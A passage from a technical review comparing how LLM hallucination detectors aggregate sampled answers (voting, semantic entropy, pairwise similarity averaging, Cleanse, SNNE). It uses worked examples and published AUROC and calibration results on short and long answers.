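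*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of classes. A scoring rule is a penalty for a forecast, calculated once the truth is known. Three common penalties lead to the three formulas. The last column gives the expected penalty if the forecast probabilities are correct.

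| Penalty | How it works | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 1 if the most likely answer is wrong, otherwise 0 | 1 − max pₖ |
| Brier loss | Squared distance between the forecast and the truth | 1 − Σ pₖ² |
| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ |

Hofman and colleagues argue that a system that withholds uncertain predictions should measure uncertainty with the loss its users care about. A hallucination detector usually has to classify an answer as right or wrong, which corresponds to zero-one loss and therefore to voting. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) extends this approach to language models, using the log and zero-one scores.

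Entropy measures how much information is missing. It is 0.97 bits for a 6–4 split and 1.36 bits for a 7–1–1–1 split. If the shares are calibrated, this is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right answer. Entropy could help estimate the effort of finding that answer, but it doesn't measure the chance that the displayed answer is wrong.

### What calibration has to mean

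If entropy ranks winning answers better than voting over the same clusters, the vote shares must be miscalibrated. Whether a model's vote shares are calibrated has to be tested. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses answer frequencies to train a model's confidence. Treating a frequency as the probability of being right assumes that the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty about the truth.

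The kind of calibration also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues mainly study confidence calibration, which concerns only the largest share and is weaker than the condition in the argument for voting. Suppose that, of all the questions with a winning share of 0.6, half split 6–4 and have a right winner 70% of the time, while the other half split 6–1–1–1–1 and have a right winner 50% of the time. The average is 60%, so the largest share is perfectly calibrated. But voting gives both kinds of question the same score, so its AUROC within this group is 0.50. Entropy gives the 6–4 questions a lower warning score, 0.67 compared with 1.23, and has an AUROC of 0.60.

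If the percentages were the other way round, entropy would have an AUROC of 0.40. The first-second distance would then be better, because it gives a higher warning when there is one strong alternative. So entropy helps only if, among questions with similar vote shares, scattered answers are a worse sign than one strong alternative. We can't tell from the formulas whether this is true, but we might be able to tell from a few hundred labelled questions, if they include enough of both kinds of split.

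Vote shares that are merely too high still put the answers in the right order, so ordinary overconfidence doesn't give entropy an advantage. The best ranking changes only if accuracy depends on how the losing votes are distributed, or if a larger share sometimes means lower accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. If answers with a share of 0.7 were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from them, so training should already have corrected the mismatch. This assumes that, before it starts writing, the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. In their tests, many models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on GSM8K were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when its share was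 well below 1. In three related models based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example responses left calibration fairly good, but further training on preferences between responses made it much worse. These measurements concern the largest share, so they don't show whether 6–4 and 6–1–1–1–1 splits differ in accuracy.

In small samples, the winning answer's share of the votes is biased upward even if the model is well calibrated. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias depends on the gap between the two most likely answers. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the winner of ten votes has an average share of 0.65. If it gives four answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is about 0.70. The leading answers in these two cases differ by 0.10 in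 probability but only by about 0.05 in average share.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues remove the upward bias by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another. That share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives the chosen answer. They prove that the method reduces calibration error on questions where the top two answers are close and makes almost no difference on easy questions. However, the detector must draw more samples or use smaller sets.

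### Grouping helps a vote as much as it helps entropy

Semantic entropy differs from an exact-match vote both in grouping paraphrases and in the formula it uses. An experiment that compares the two methods can't show which difference caused an improvement.

Seven of the original ten samples give Canberra as the capital of Australia, in four different wordings, and three give Sydney. By comparison, when asked about a date, the model answers "1912" five times and "1915" five times.

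| Warning score | Australia, by wording | Australia, by meaning | Date question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Both formulas give the Australian question the higher warning when answers are grouped by wording and the lower one when they are grouped by meaning. The improvement comes entirely from the grouping, and a vote over semantic clusters achieves all of it. A fair test of entropy therefore has to apply both formulas to the same clusters. Lin and colleagues tested several formulas with several similarity measures and found that the choice of similarity measure generally mattered more than the choice of formula.

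### When the equivalence test makes mistakes

Exact matching treats paraphrases as different answers, and word overlap can rate contradictory answers as more similar than paraphrases. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of five distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.60. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share one of four, so their similarity is 0.25.

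Differences in wording can reverse the ranking of two sets of answers. Suppose a model answers in a full sentence every time, naming Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. If the Canberra and Sydney sentences have a similarity of 0.60, the average over all pairs is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.83, so the warning score is 0.17. Now suppose the model names Canberra all ten times, five times as a single word and five times in the full sentence. If the two forms have a similarity of 0.25, the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.63, and the warning score is 0.38. The averaging detector gives the second set a higher warning score even though all ten answers name the same city.

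The change of format causes most of the problem here. If every answer to every question followed the template "The capital is …" with a one-word name, the warning score would always be 0.4 × (1 − Σ pₖ²). The scores would be smaller than with a perfect equivalence test, but they would rank the questions in the same order. Word overlap is therefore safest when the prompt enforces a fixed format.

Changing the formula doesn't repair a poor similarity measure. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, define an entropy-like score that works with graded similarities and needs no clusters:

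−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(sᵢ, sⱼ) / τ),

where f is the similarity of two samples and τ is a scale factor. They prove that semantic entropy calculated from cluster counts is a special case, in which samples in the same cluster all have the same similarity and samples in different clusters contribute nothing. One version of this score averages minus the logarithm of each sample's mean similarity to all the samples. With Jaccard similarity, it gives 0.19 for the samples that disagree about the capital and 0.47 for those that all name Canberra, so it makes the same mistake as the plain average.

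Entailment models handle paraphrases better, but they can also fail. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many students became heroes. One response was "These three became heroes" and another listed three names. Both indicated three students, but the entailment model scored their similarity at 0.015. Their Jaccard similarity would be 0 because they share no words.

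False splits of this kind affect entropy more than voting. Suppose all ten samples for one question have the same meaning, but the equivalence test wrongly puts each of two samples in its own cluster. For another question, the samples really do split seven to three.

| Warning score | Two false splits, 8–1–1 | Real disagreement, 7–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise averaging | 0.34 | 0.42 |
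| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Of the three rules, only entropy gives the higher warning to the question whose answers do not really disagree. Voting has the advantage here when the equivalence test is noisy. Clusters of one sample are useful to entropy only if they usually contain different answers rather than paraphrases that the test misread.

### Scoring the question or the answer

Even with perfect clusters, entropy can mislead when the main answer is not the majority answer. Entropy, the winner's vote share and the pairwise average each produce one score for the whole question, so each score stays the same whether the user sees Canberra or Sydney.

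An answer-level score separates the two cases. With seven Canberra samples and three Sydney samples, the mean inconsistency is 0.7 if the main answer is Sydney and 0.3 if it is Canberra. With a perfect equivalence test, the mean inconsistency equals 1 minus the main answer's vote share, so averaging and voting give the same number.

Xia and colleagues list both a question-level and an answer-level version of a score called the variation ratio. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an answer-level score and makes the comparisons with an entailment model.

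How much an answer-level score helps depends on how the system picks the main answer. Suppose every question in a large set has two answers with calibrated shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the user sees one answer drawn at random. Every question has the same entropy, so entropy has an AUROC of 0.50. The main answer's own share has an AUROC of 0.67, because it distinguishes majority answers from minority ones. This advantage disappears if the system always shows the majority answer, and generating the main answer at low temperature usually comes close to doing that.

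Sometimes a detector has to decide whether to give a warning before the user's answer is chosen, for example when the warning determines whether the model answers at all. If the model will then give one random sample and the shares are calibrated, pairwise averaging is the best choice. The model gives answer k with probability pₖ, and that answer is right with probability pₖ, so the chance of a right answer is Σ pₖ². The 6–4 and 7–1–1–1 splits tie because a random answer would be right 52% of the time in both, although the winning answers would be right 60% and 70% of the time, respectively.

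### Conditions that favour each rule

In the table, "derived" means that the conclusion follows mathematically if the condition holds. Checking whether a particular model and equivalence test meet the condition still requires labelled answers. The check may need repeating for each new use, since Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of detection scores changed substantially between tasks and models.

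| Condition | Rule it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has at most two different answers | None: all three rank questions identically | Derived |
| There are five samples or fewer | None clearly: the rules never contradict one another, but voting has more ties | Derived; whether breaking the ties helps needs data |
| The shares are fully calibrated and the user sees the winning answer | Voting over clusters | Derived; calibration needs data |
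| The shares are fully calibrated and the user sees a separate main answer | Mean inconsistency with that answer, or equivalently its own vote share | Derived; calibration needs data |
| The shares are fully calibrated and the detector must score the question before the model gives a random answer | Pairwise averaging | Derived; calibration needs data |
| At the same vote share, scattered answers are wrong more often than two-way splits | Semantic entropy | Derived; the pattern of errors needs data |
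| At the same vote share, a strong rival is a worse sign than scattered answers | First-second distance | Derived; the pattern of errors needs data |
| The model phrases the same answer in many ways | Any of the three rules over clusters, instead of an exact-match vote | Derived for an accurate equivalence test; its accuracy needs data |
| The equivalence test often separates single answers from their cluster by mistake | Voting over clusters | Shown by example; the size of the effect needs data |
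| Answers are only partly equivalent and the similarity scores are reliable | Averaging of graded scores | Needs data |

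## What experiments on short answers show

Published comparisons of aggregation rules often change both the rule and the equivalence test, so either may explain a higher AUROC. The results also depend on how the experiment labels answers as right or wrong.

### Questions with a fixed answer format

Maths problems come closest to a fair test because a program can compare numbers exactly. Lyu and colleagues found that neither the vote share nor the first-second distance was better calibrated for every model. Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-3.5 and Qwen-turbo, a commercial model from Alibaba. They sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.4 for each of 768 GSM8K problems and 768 SVAMP problems.

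Their measure was the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If 60% of the answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40% fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.65, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

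Huang and colleagues tested five confidence scores. If n samples contain k different answers, H is their entropy, n₁ is the winner's number of votes and nⱼ is the number for a losing answer j, three of the scores are

entropy score = 1 − H / ln k,  answer-count score = 1 − k/n  and  pairwise score = Πⱼ n₁ / (n₁ + nⱼ).

The other two are the vote share and the first-second distance. The table gives the calibration error of each, so lower is better.

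| Confidence score | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, SVAMP | Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | Qwen-turbo, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.154 | 0.196 |
| First-second distance | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.173 |
| Entropy score | 0.291 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| Answer-count score | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.145 | 0.163 |
| Pairwise score | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.194 |

The vote share was the best or second-best score for GPT-3.5 and the worst for Qwen-turbo. Much of this difference probably comes from the scale of the scores. The same split of ten samples produces very different numbers:

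| Split | Vote share | First-second distance | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 7–1–1–1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Qwen-turbo was overconfident, with vote shares higher than its accuracy. A score that gives lower numbers partly corrects this, but it makes GPT-3.5's confidence far too low. A detector that only ranks answers doesn't need this correction, so these errors don't show which score would have the best AUROC.

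The entropy score can also rank sets of answers differently from semantic entropy. Ordinary entropy is higher for a 7–1–1–1 split than for a 6–4 split, but dividing by ln k reverses that order, as the table shows. It also gives a confidence of 0 to both ten different answers and an even split between two. The high errors for GPT-3.5 are therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy.

Changing how the model samples had a more consistent effect than changing the formula. In Mirror-Consistency, the model reflects on each disagreement before it answers again. This lowered the calibration error in 16 of 20 comparisons, even though it used 10 answers per question instead of 20. For Qwen-turbo on SVAMP, the vote share's calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.103. The gain was much smaller where the vote share was already well calibrated, as with GPT-3.5 on SVAMP, where the error fell from 0.044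 to 0.042.

### Early tests on free answers

When answers are free text, the comparison also depends on how well the detector groups those with the same meaning. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on OPT, semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than the number of clusters did. Both scores used the same clusters, so differences in grouping can't explain the gap. But only semantic entropy used the model's token probabilities, so its advantage may have come from that extra information, the entropy formula or both.

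Lin and colleagues worked from text alone and found that a simple measure of how much the samples differ in meaning could reliably predict answer quality. Their degree-matrix score averages similarities over all pairs, so the result was early evidence that a detector can work well without forming clusters.

### Does clustering improve on an average?

Joo and Cho (2025), in *Cleanse*, tested this on four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Their data came from CoQA and SQuAD, two sets of questions about supplied passages. For each sample, they took an embedding from a middle layer of the model that wrote it. Their baseline was the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of samples. Their own score first clusters the samples with an entailment model and then computes

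Cleanse = (sum of similarities within clusters) / (sum of similarities over all pairs).

A high value means high confidence. Suppose ten samples form two clusters of seven and three, with a similarity of 0.9 inside each cluster and 0.7 between them. There are 24 pairs inside the clusters and 21 between them, so the mean similarity is 0.81 and the Cleanse score is 21.6 / 36.3 = 0.60. If ten samples instead all mean the same thing, but their phrasing varies so much that the mean similarity is 0.80, the plain mean gives them slightly less confidence than the split samples. Cleanse gives them the maximum of 1, because every pair is inside the same cluster.

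| Model | SQuAD, word overlap | SQuAD, mean cosine | SQuAD, Cleanse | CoQA, word overlap | CoQA, mean cosine | CoQA, Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.769 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.794 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.789 | 0.811 | 0.828 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.690 | 0.659 | 0.759 | 0.749 | 0.741 | 0.802 |

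Cleanse had the highest AUROC every time. Its lead over the mean cosine was between 0.008 and 0.021 for the three LLaMA models, but 0.100 and 0.061 for Mistral.

Joo and Cho attribute the improvement to treating similarity between clusters as a penalty. But Cleanse also uses an entailment model, which the mean cosine does not. If all the similarities were equal, the Cleanse score would be the fraction of pairs that the entailment model puts in the same cluster, or 24/45 = 0.53 in the seven-to-three example. That is pairwise averaging with a different equivalence test. The results for Mistral fit the explanation that the improvement comes from the entailment model, since Mistral's embeddings did worse than word overlap and left more room for an entailment model to help. The experiment is good evidence that an entailment model helps, but it doesn't show that clusters are better than an average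 of the entailment model's own scores. It also didn't include a vote or semantic entropy over the same clusters.

### Forty-six scores on the same samples

Agnimo and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and used this shared set for every score that relies on sampled answers. One entailment model made all the entailment judgments between samples. The four tasks were:

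- **PreciseWikiQA**, short factual questions whose reference answers average about six tokens.
- **LongWiki**, long factual answers, which count as errors if too few of their claims have support in Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal**, questions about invented things, where the right response is to reject the premise.
- **RAGTruth**, summaries and other texts that have to stay faithful to a supplied source.

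The 2026 study used Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. RAGTruth limited the choice of models because its human labels cover answers from only a few. The three models tested are weak by current standards. Excluding refusals, 86% of Mistral 7B's answers and 93% of Llama 2 7B's answers on PreciseWikiQA were wrong.

The table gives AUROCs for the two smaller models, with Mistral first in each cell. The last two rows need no extra samples.

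| Warning score | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − vote share over clusters | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Number of clusters | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.46 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.48 |
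| Improbability of the main answer | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Length of the main answer | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

On the short answers of PreciseWikiQA, all four sampling scores worked fairly well and had similar AUROCs. The vote share and the number of clusters differed by only 0.02 for each model, although the vote share ignores small clusters and the number of clusters gives them full weight. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, partly because there were few correct answers (269 for Mistral and 130 for Llama 2 7B). The scores use the same questions and samples, so the difference between two of them is probably more precise than the individual AUROCs, but a gap of 0.02 is still weak evidence. If the gap is real, it suggests that scattered answers were a slightly stronger sign of hallucination than one strong rival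 answer. If the shares had been calibrated, the vote share would have been the better score.

The probability of the main answer did about as well as the four sampling scores for these two models. Computing it takes one run of the model instead of eleven, but it requires token probabilities.

Llama 2 13B produced a larger difference. Its AUROC on PreciseWikiQA was 0.72 with the degree matrix and 0.70 with the number of clusters, but only 0.59 with semantic entropy. The clusters can't be the cause, since the number of clusters depends on them too. The weighting is a more likely explanation. The study added up the raw probabilities of the samples in each cluster without adjusting for length, so one short answer can outweigh many long ones. Suppose ten samples give ten different answers, one short with a probability of 0.1 and nine longer ones with a probability of 0.001 each. The short answer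 then gets 92% of the total weight, and the entropy is 0.47. Weighting each cluster by its share of the samples would give an entropy of 2.30, which reflects the complete disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues do adjust for length, and their count-based version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the one based on probabilities. The 0.59 is therefore a poor result for one version of semantic entropy, and doesn't show that entropy is a worse formula than a vote or a count. Grouping answers by meaning also added very little in this version. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, scored 0.73, 0.70 and 0.57 for the three models, compared with 0.74, 0.71 and 0.59 for semantic entropy.

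The first four scores in the table rate the question, regardless of which answer the user sees. Semantic density, another of the 46 scores, rates the main answer by how close the samples are to it in meaning. It reached 0.79, 0.72 and 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, with the best result for Llama 2 13B and results close to the degree matrix for the other two models. This fits the argument for scoring the answer itself, although semantic density also uses token probabilities.

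These scores are all far below the score of a method that is given the correct answer. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, averaged 0.90 when it checked how much of the reference answer each response contained.

### The similarity measure matters more than the formula

Agnimo and colleagues also computed the degree-matrix score and the eigenvalue score from three tables of similarities, based on entailment, the absence of contradiction, and Jaccard word overlap. The formula and the similarities can therefore be varied separately. Each cell gives the AUROC on PreciseWikiQA for Mistral, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in that order.

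| Similarity measure | Degree matrix (average over pairs) | Eigenvalue score (continuous number of meanings) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Absence of contradiction | 0.77 / 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.61 / 0.66 |
| Jaccard word overlap | 0.70 / 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.62 |

Switching between the two formulas changes the AUROC by at most 0.02, while switching between similarity measures changes the degree-matrix result by 0.09 or 0.10. The pattern holds across all 12 combinations of task and model. The two formulas never differ by more than 0.03, while the best and worst similarity measures for the degree matrix differ by 0.04 to 0.20. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found on other models.

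The choice of formula can matter more once the detector has grouped answers into clusters by similarity. On RAGTruth, Mistral's AUROC was 0.31 with the vote share and 0.48 with the number of clusters. On NonExistentRefusal, it was 0.59 with the vote share and 0.44 with the number of clusters. For short factual answers, though, a developer would probably gain more by improving how the detector compares the answers' meanings than by replacing an average with a count.

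Making a hard decision about each pair of answers may also lose information. For Mistral on PreciseWikiQA, graded entailment scores with the degree matrix gave 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the vote share and 0.78 for the number of clusters. For Llama 2 7B, the three results were within 0.02 of one another. Graded scores are a reasonable default when the entailment model provides them, but there is little evidence of a large gain.

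### Rankings seldom carry over to another task

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a score chosen on one set of questions can be used on others. They ranked all the scores for each combination of task and model and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of pairs of scores that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

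With the same model and a different task, the average tau was between 0.09 and 0.13. Ignoring ties, this means that two rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs, barely more than a coin toss would. With the same task and a different model, agreement was much better on some tasks:

| Task | Tau between models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LongWiki | 0.71 | 86% |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
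| RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

A test on short factual questions is a fairly good guide to how another model of this kind will behave on similar questions, but a poor guide to other tasks. For example, computing the degree-matrix score from entailment beat computing it from the absence of contradiction by 0.03 to 0.09 with every model on PreciseWikiQA, but was worse by 0.06 to 0.10 with every model on LongWiki.

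On RAGTruth, several AUROCs fell well below 0.5, so faithful answers tended to get higher warning scores than unfaithful ones. One possible reason is that RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. If one kind of text has many unsupported claims but little variation between samples, it will lower the overall AUROC even if the score works within each kind. Reversing the vote-share score would raise Mistral's AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69 but lower Llama 2 7B's from 0.52 to 0.48.

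Averaged over all 12 combinations, the three cluster-based rules were practically tied. Among about 50 scores, the vote share had a mean rank of 22.8, semantic entropy 23.6 and the number of clusters 23.9. Answer length, which doesn't involve sampling, ranked slightly better at 21.2. Each rule's rank had a standard deviation of about ten places.

### How the labels can change the winner

An AUROC depends on which answers the experiment labels as wrong. Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage. Let a be the fraction of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and b the fraction labelled right that are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the warning scores, the measured AUROC is

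0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.71, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.64. Both scores drop, but the detectors' order stays the same.

This may explain why the rankings of the scores hardly changed when Agnimo and colleagues replaced their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with Qwen2.5 72B, even though the two judges often labeled individual answers differently. The rankings had correlations between 0.91 and 0.995 over nine combinations of task and model. On LongWiki, however, the judges' right-or-wrong labels for Mistral matched only 72% of the time. On PreciseWikiQA, the study excluded 511 of Llama 2 7B's 2,000 answers as refusals or unverifiable based on the new judge's labels, compared with 233 under the first judge. Stable rankings therefore don't prove that the labels are accurate, and the two judges may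 also share some mistakes.

Mistakes that depend on an answer's form are more dangerous because the detector may react to the same thing. Joo and Cho counted an answer as right only if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.7. Suppose the reference is "Canberra", and ROUGE-L combines precision and recall in the usual way. Four correct answers then get these scores:

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Label with a threshold of 0.7 | Label with a threshold of 0.45 |
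|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1.00 | Right | Right |
| "Canberra, Australia" | 0.67 | Wrong | Right |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.50 | Wrong | Right |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.40 | Wrong | Wrong |

The size of a reported gain depends on the threshold for labelling an answer correct. When Joo and Cho raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, Cleanse's lead over word overlap grew for every model and dataset. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because a stricter threshold could also favour word overlap. A model that answers in full sentences gets more "wrong" labels, and its samples may also vary more in wording, so a detector based on word overlap would get credit for warnings about answers that are in fact right.

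Joo and Cho also measured the correlation between each confidence score and the ROUGE-L value itself, without a threshold. Cleanse beat the plain mean cosine in all eight comparisons by AUROC, but the mean cosine had the higher correlation in two of them, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B on CoQA.

The difference between word overlap and a judging model can be even larger. Agnimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between ROUGE, a learned similarity score and several judging models substantially changed the ranking of the detection methods. The proposed remedy was to average the results over several judges. Agnimo and colleagues' own check compared only two judging models, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

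Some questions have no single correct answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible. If the reference contains only 2017, a main answer of 2018 counts as a hallucination. Samples that split between the two years produce a high warning score whichever year the user sees, so whether the detector is scored as right depends on which year the reference gives.

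### Combining several scores

Since no score is best everywhere, a detector could combine two that use different information. CocoaMSP, one of the scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested, multiplies the negative log-probability of the main answer by the average dissimilarity of the sampled texts. The product is high only if the main answer is improbable and the texts differ in meaning. The table shows how much this changed the AUROC compared with using the main answer's probability alone.

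| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| LongWiki | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| RAGTruth | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| NonExistentRefusal | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The combination helped all three models on the first two tasks and hurt all three on the others, probably because dissimilarity is useful only on some tasks. Average word overlap, a simpler measure of dissimilarity, had a mean AUROC of 0.67 on PreciseWikiQA but only 0.33 on NonExistentRefusal, where including a similar signal would make the ranking worse. Even on PreciseWikiQA, the combination did better than the degree matrix alone for Llama 2 7B, at 0.75 compared with 0.72, but worse for the other two models.

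Other combinations did no better than one of their components alone. SAR gives more weight to important words and to samples that resemble other samples. Its average AUROC on PreciseWikiQA was 0.71, the same as a version that weights only the samples. HUQ-MD averages two percentiles, one for how improbable the answer is and one for how far its internal representation lies from those of training examples. On all four tasks, its average results matched those of length-normalised improbability alone to two decimals. Perhaps nearly every test answer was farther away than the training examples, which would give those answers the same distance percentile, so that only improbability affected their ranking.

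How much a combination can gain depends on how closely its parts are correlated. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.72 and follow bell curves with equal spread for right and wrong answers. If their correlation within each group is ρ, their average has an AUROC of

Φ(z √(2 / (1 + ρ))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z = 0.583 is the value for which Φ(z) = 0.72. With no correlation, the average reaches 0.80. With a correlation of 0.8, it reaches only 0.73.

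In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, the main answer's probability and CocoaMSP ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.78. A contradiction-based measure of how much the samples differ in meaning correlated only weakly with the other leading scores. It also had a higher average AUROC on PreciseWikiQA than the main answer's probability (0.74 versus 0.71), so these two would be sensible candidates to combine for short factual answers. Agnimo and colleagues did not test that pair, and the contradiction-based measure averaged only 0.40 on RAGTruth, so anyone combining them needs labelled answers from the intended task.

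## Longer answers: when clusters break down

Samples share a cluster only if they mean the same thing. That is common when the answer is a name or a date, but a paragraph contains many details, and two paragraphs are equivalent only if they match on every one. Suppose a model writes two biographies of a physicist that agree on her birthplace, education and prizes, but one says she was born in 1931 and the other says 1932. Neither implies the other, so they go into separate clusters. They would also be separated if only one mentioned her sister, even if everything in both were true, because the other would not imply that she had one.

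If two samples match on each detail with probability q, independently of the other details, they match on all k details with probability qᵏ.

| Details in the answer | Chance of a full match, q = 0.99 | Chance of a full match, q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 |

*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that biographies written by six models contained an average of 36 to 52 separate facts each. With fifty details and q = 0.90, only 0.2 of the 45 pairs among ten samples are equivalent on average. Nearly every sample then forms its own cluster, and the entropy calculated from cluster counts is at its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Accurate and invented biographies get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

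An exact-match vote fails in the same way. Ten different texts get one vote each, so 1 minus the vote share is 0.9 for every question and the first-second distance is 0. Zhang and colleagues also consider voting ineffective for choosing a long answer. Averaging similarity over pairs doesn't require any two samples to match. Two biographies that differ in one year can still be highly similar, and they should score higher than two that describe different careers.

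### How much length matters

The problem starts well before answers reach the length of a biography. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on the question set SQuAD, average answer length and the number of clusters had a rank correlation of 0.83. Across five question sets, this model's answers averaged only 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. In *SeSE* (2025), about 30% of SQuAD questions produced six or more clusters.

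Agnimo and colleagues tested the same scores on short answers (PreciseWikiQA) and long ones (LongWiki). The table gives the average AUROC over their three models.

| Warning score | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Degree matrix, absence of contradiction | 0.69 | 0.65 |
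| Average of entailment against contradiction | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The two cluster-based scores fell almost to chance. Averaging did better on long answers, but only when the score did not treat omissions as disagreement. A long answer usually leaves out something that another sample includes, and an entailment model should label the pair neutral. This lowers the plain entailment average for both good and bad answers. The scores in the last two rows avoid this problem because one treats neutral pairs as similar and the other ignores the neutral class.

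Even 0.65 is a modest result, and the labels may be partly responsible. LongWiki combines the fraction of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to 32, and counts an answer as an error if the combined score is below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error because it is short, which a detector that looks for false statements can't be expected to catch.

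Clustering tends to exaggerate the disagreement between long answers, but averaging a coarse similarity measure over whole answers can hide it. Zhang and colleagues found that long texts on the same subject can all look similar. In two of their examples, the older methods indicated low uncertainty for both a mostly accurate answer and one with many false statements.

### Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy

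The entropy-like score of Nguyen and colleagues that needs no clusters is called Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE). They designed it for answers of one long sentence. As a reminder, the formula is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(sᵢ, sⱼ) / τ),

with f for the similarity and τ for the scale factor. For each sample, the detector adds up the exponentials of its similarities to all the samples, including itself, and takes the logarithm. It then averages over the samples and reverses the sign, so a higher value means more uncertainty.

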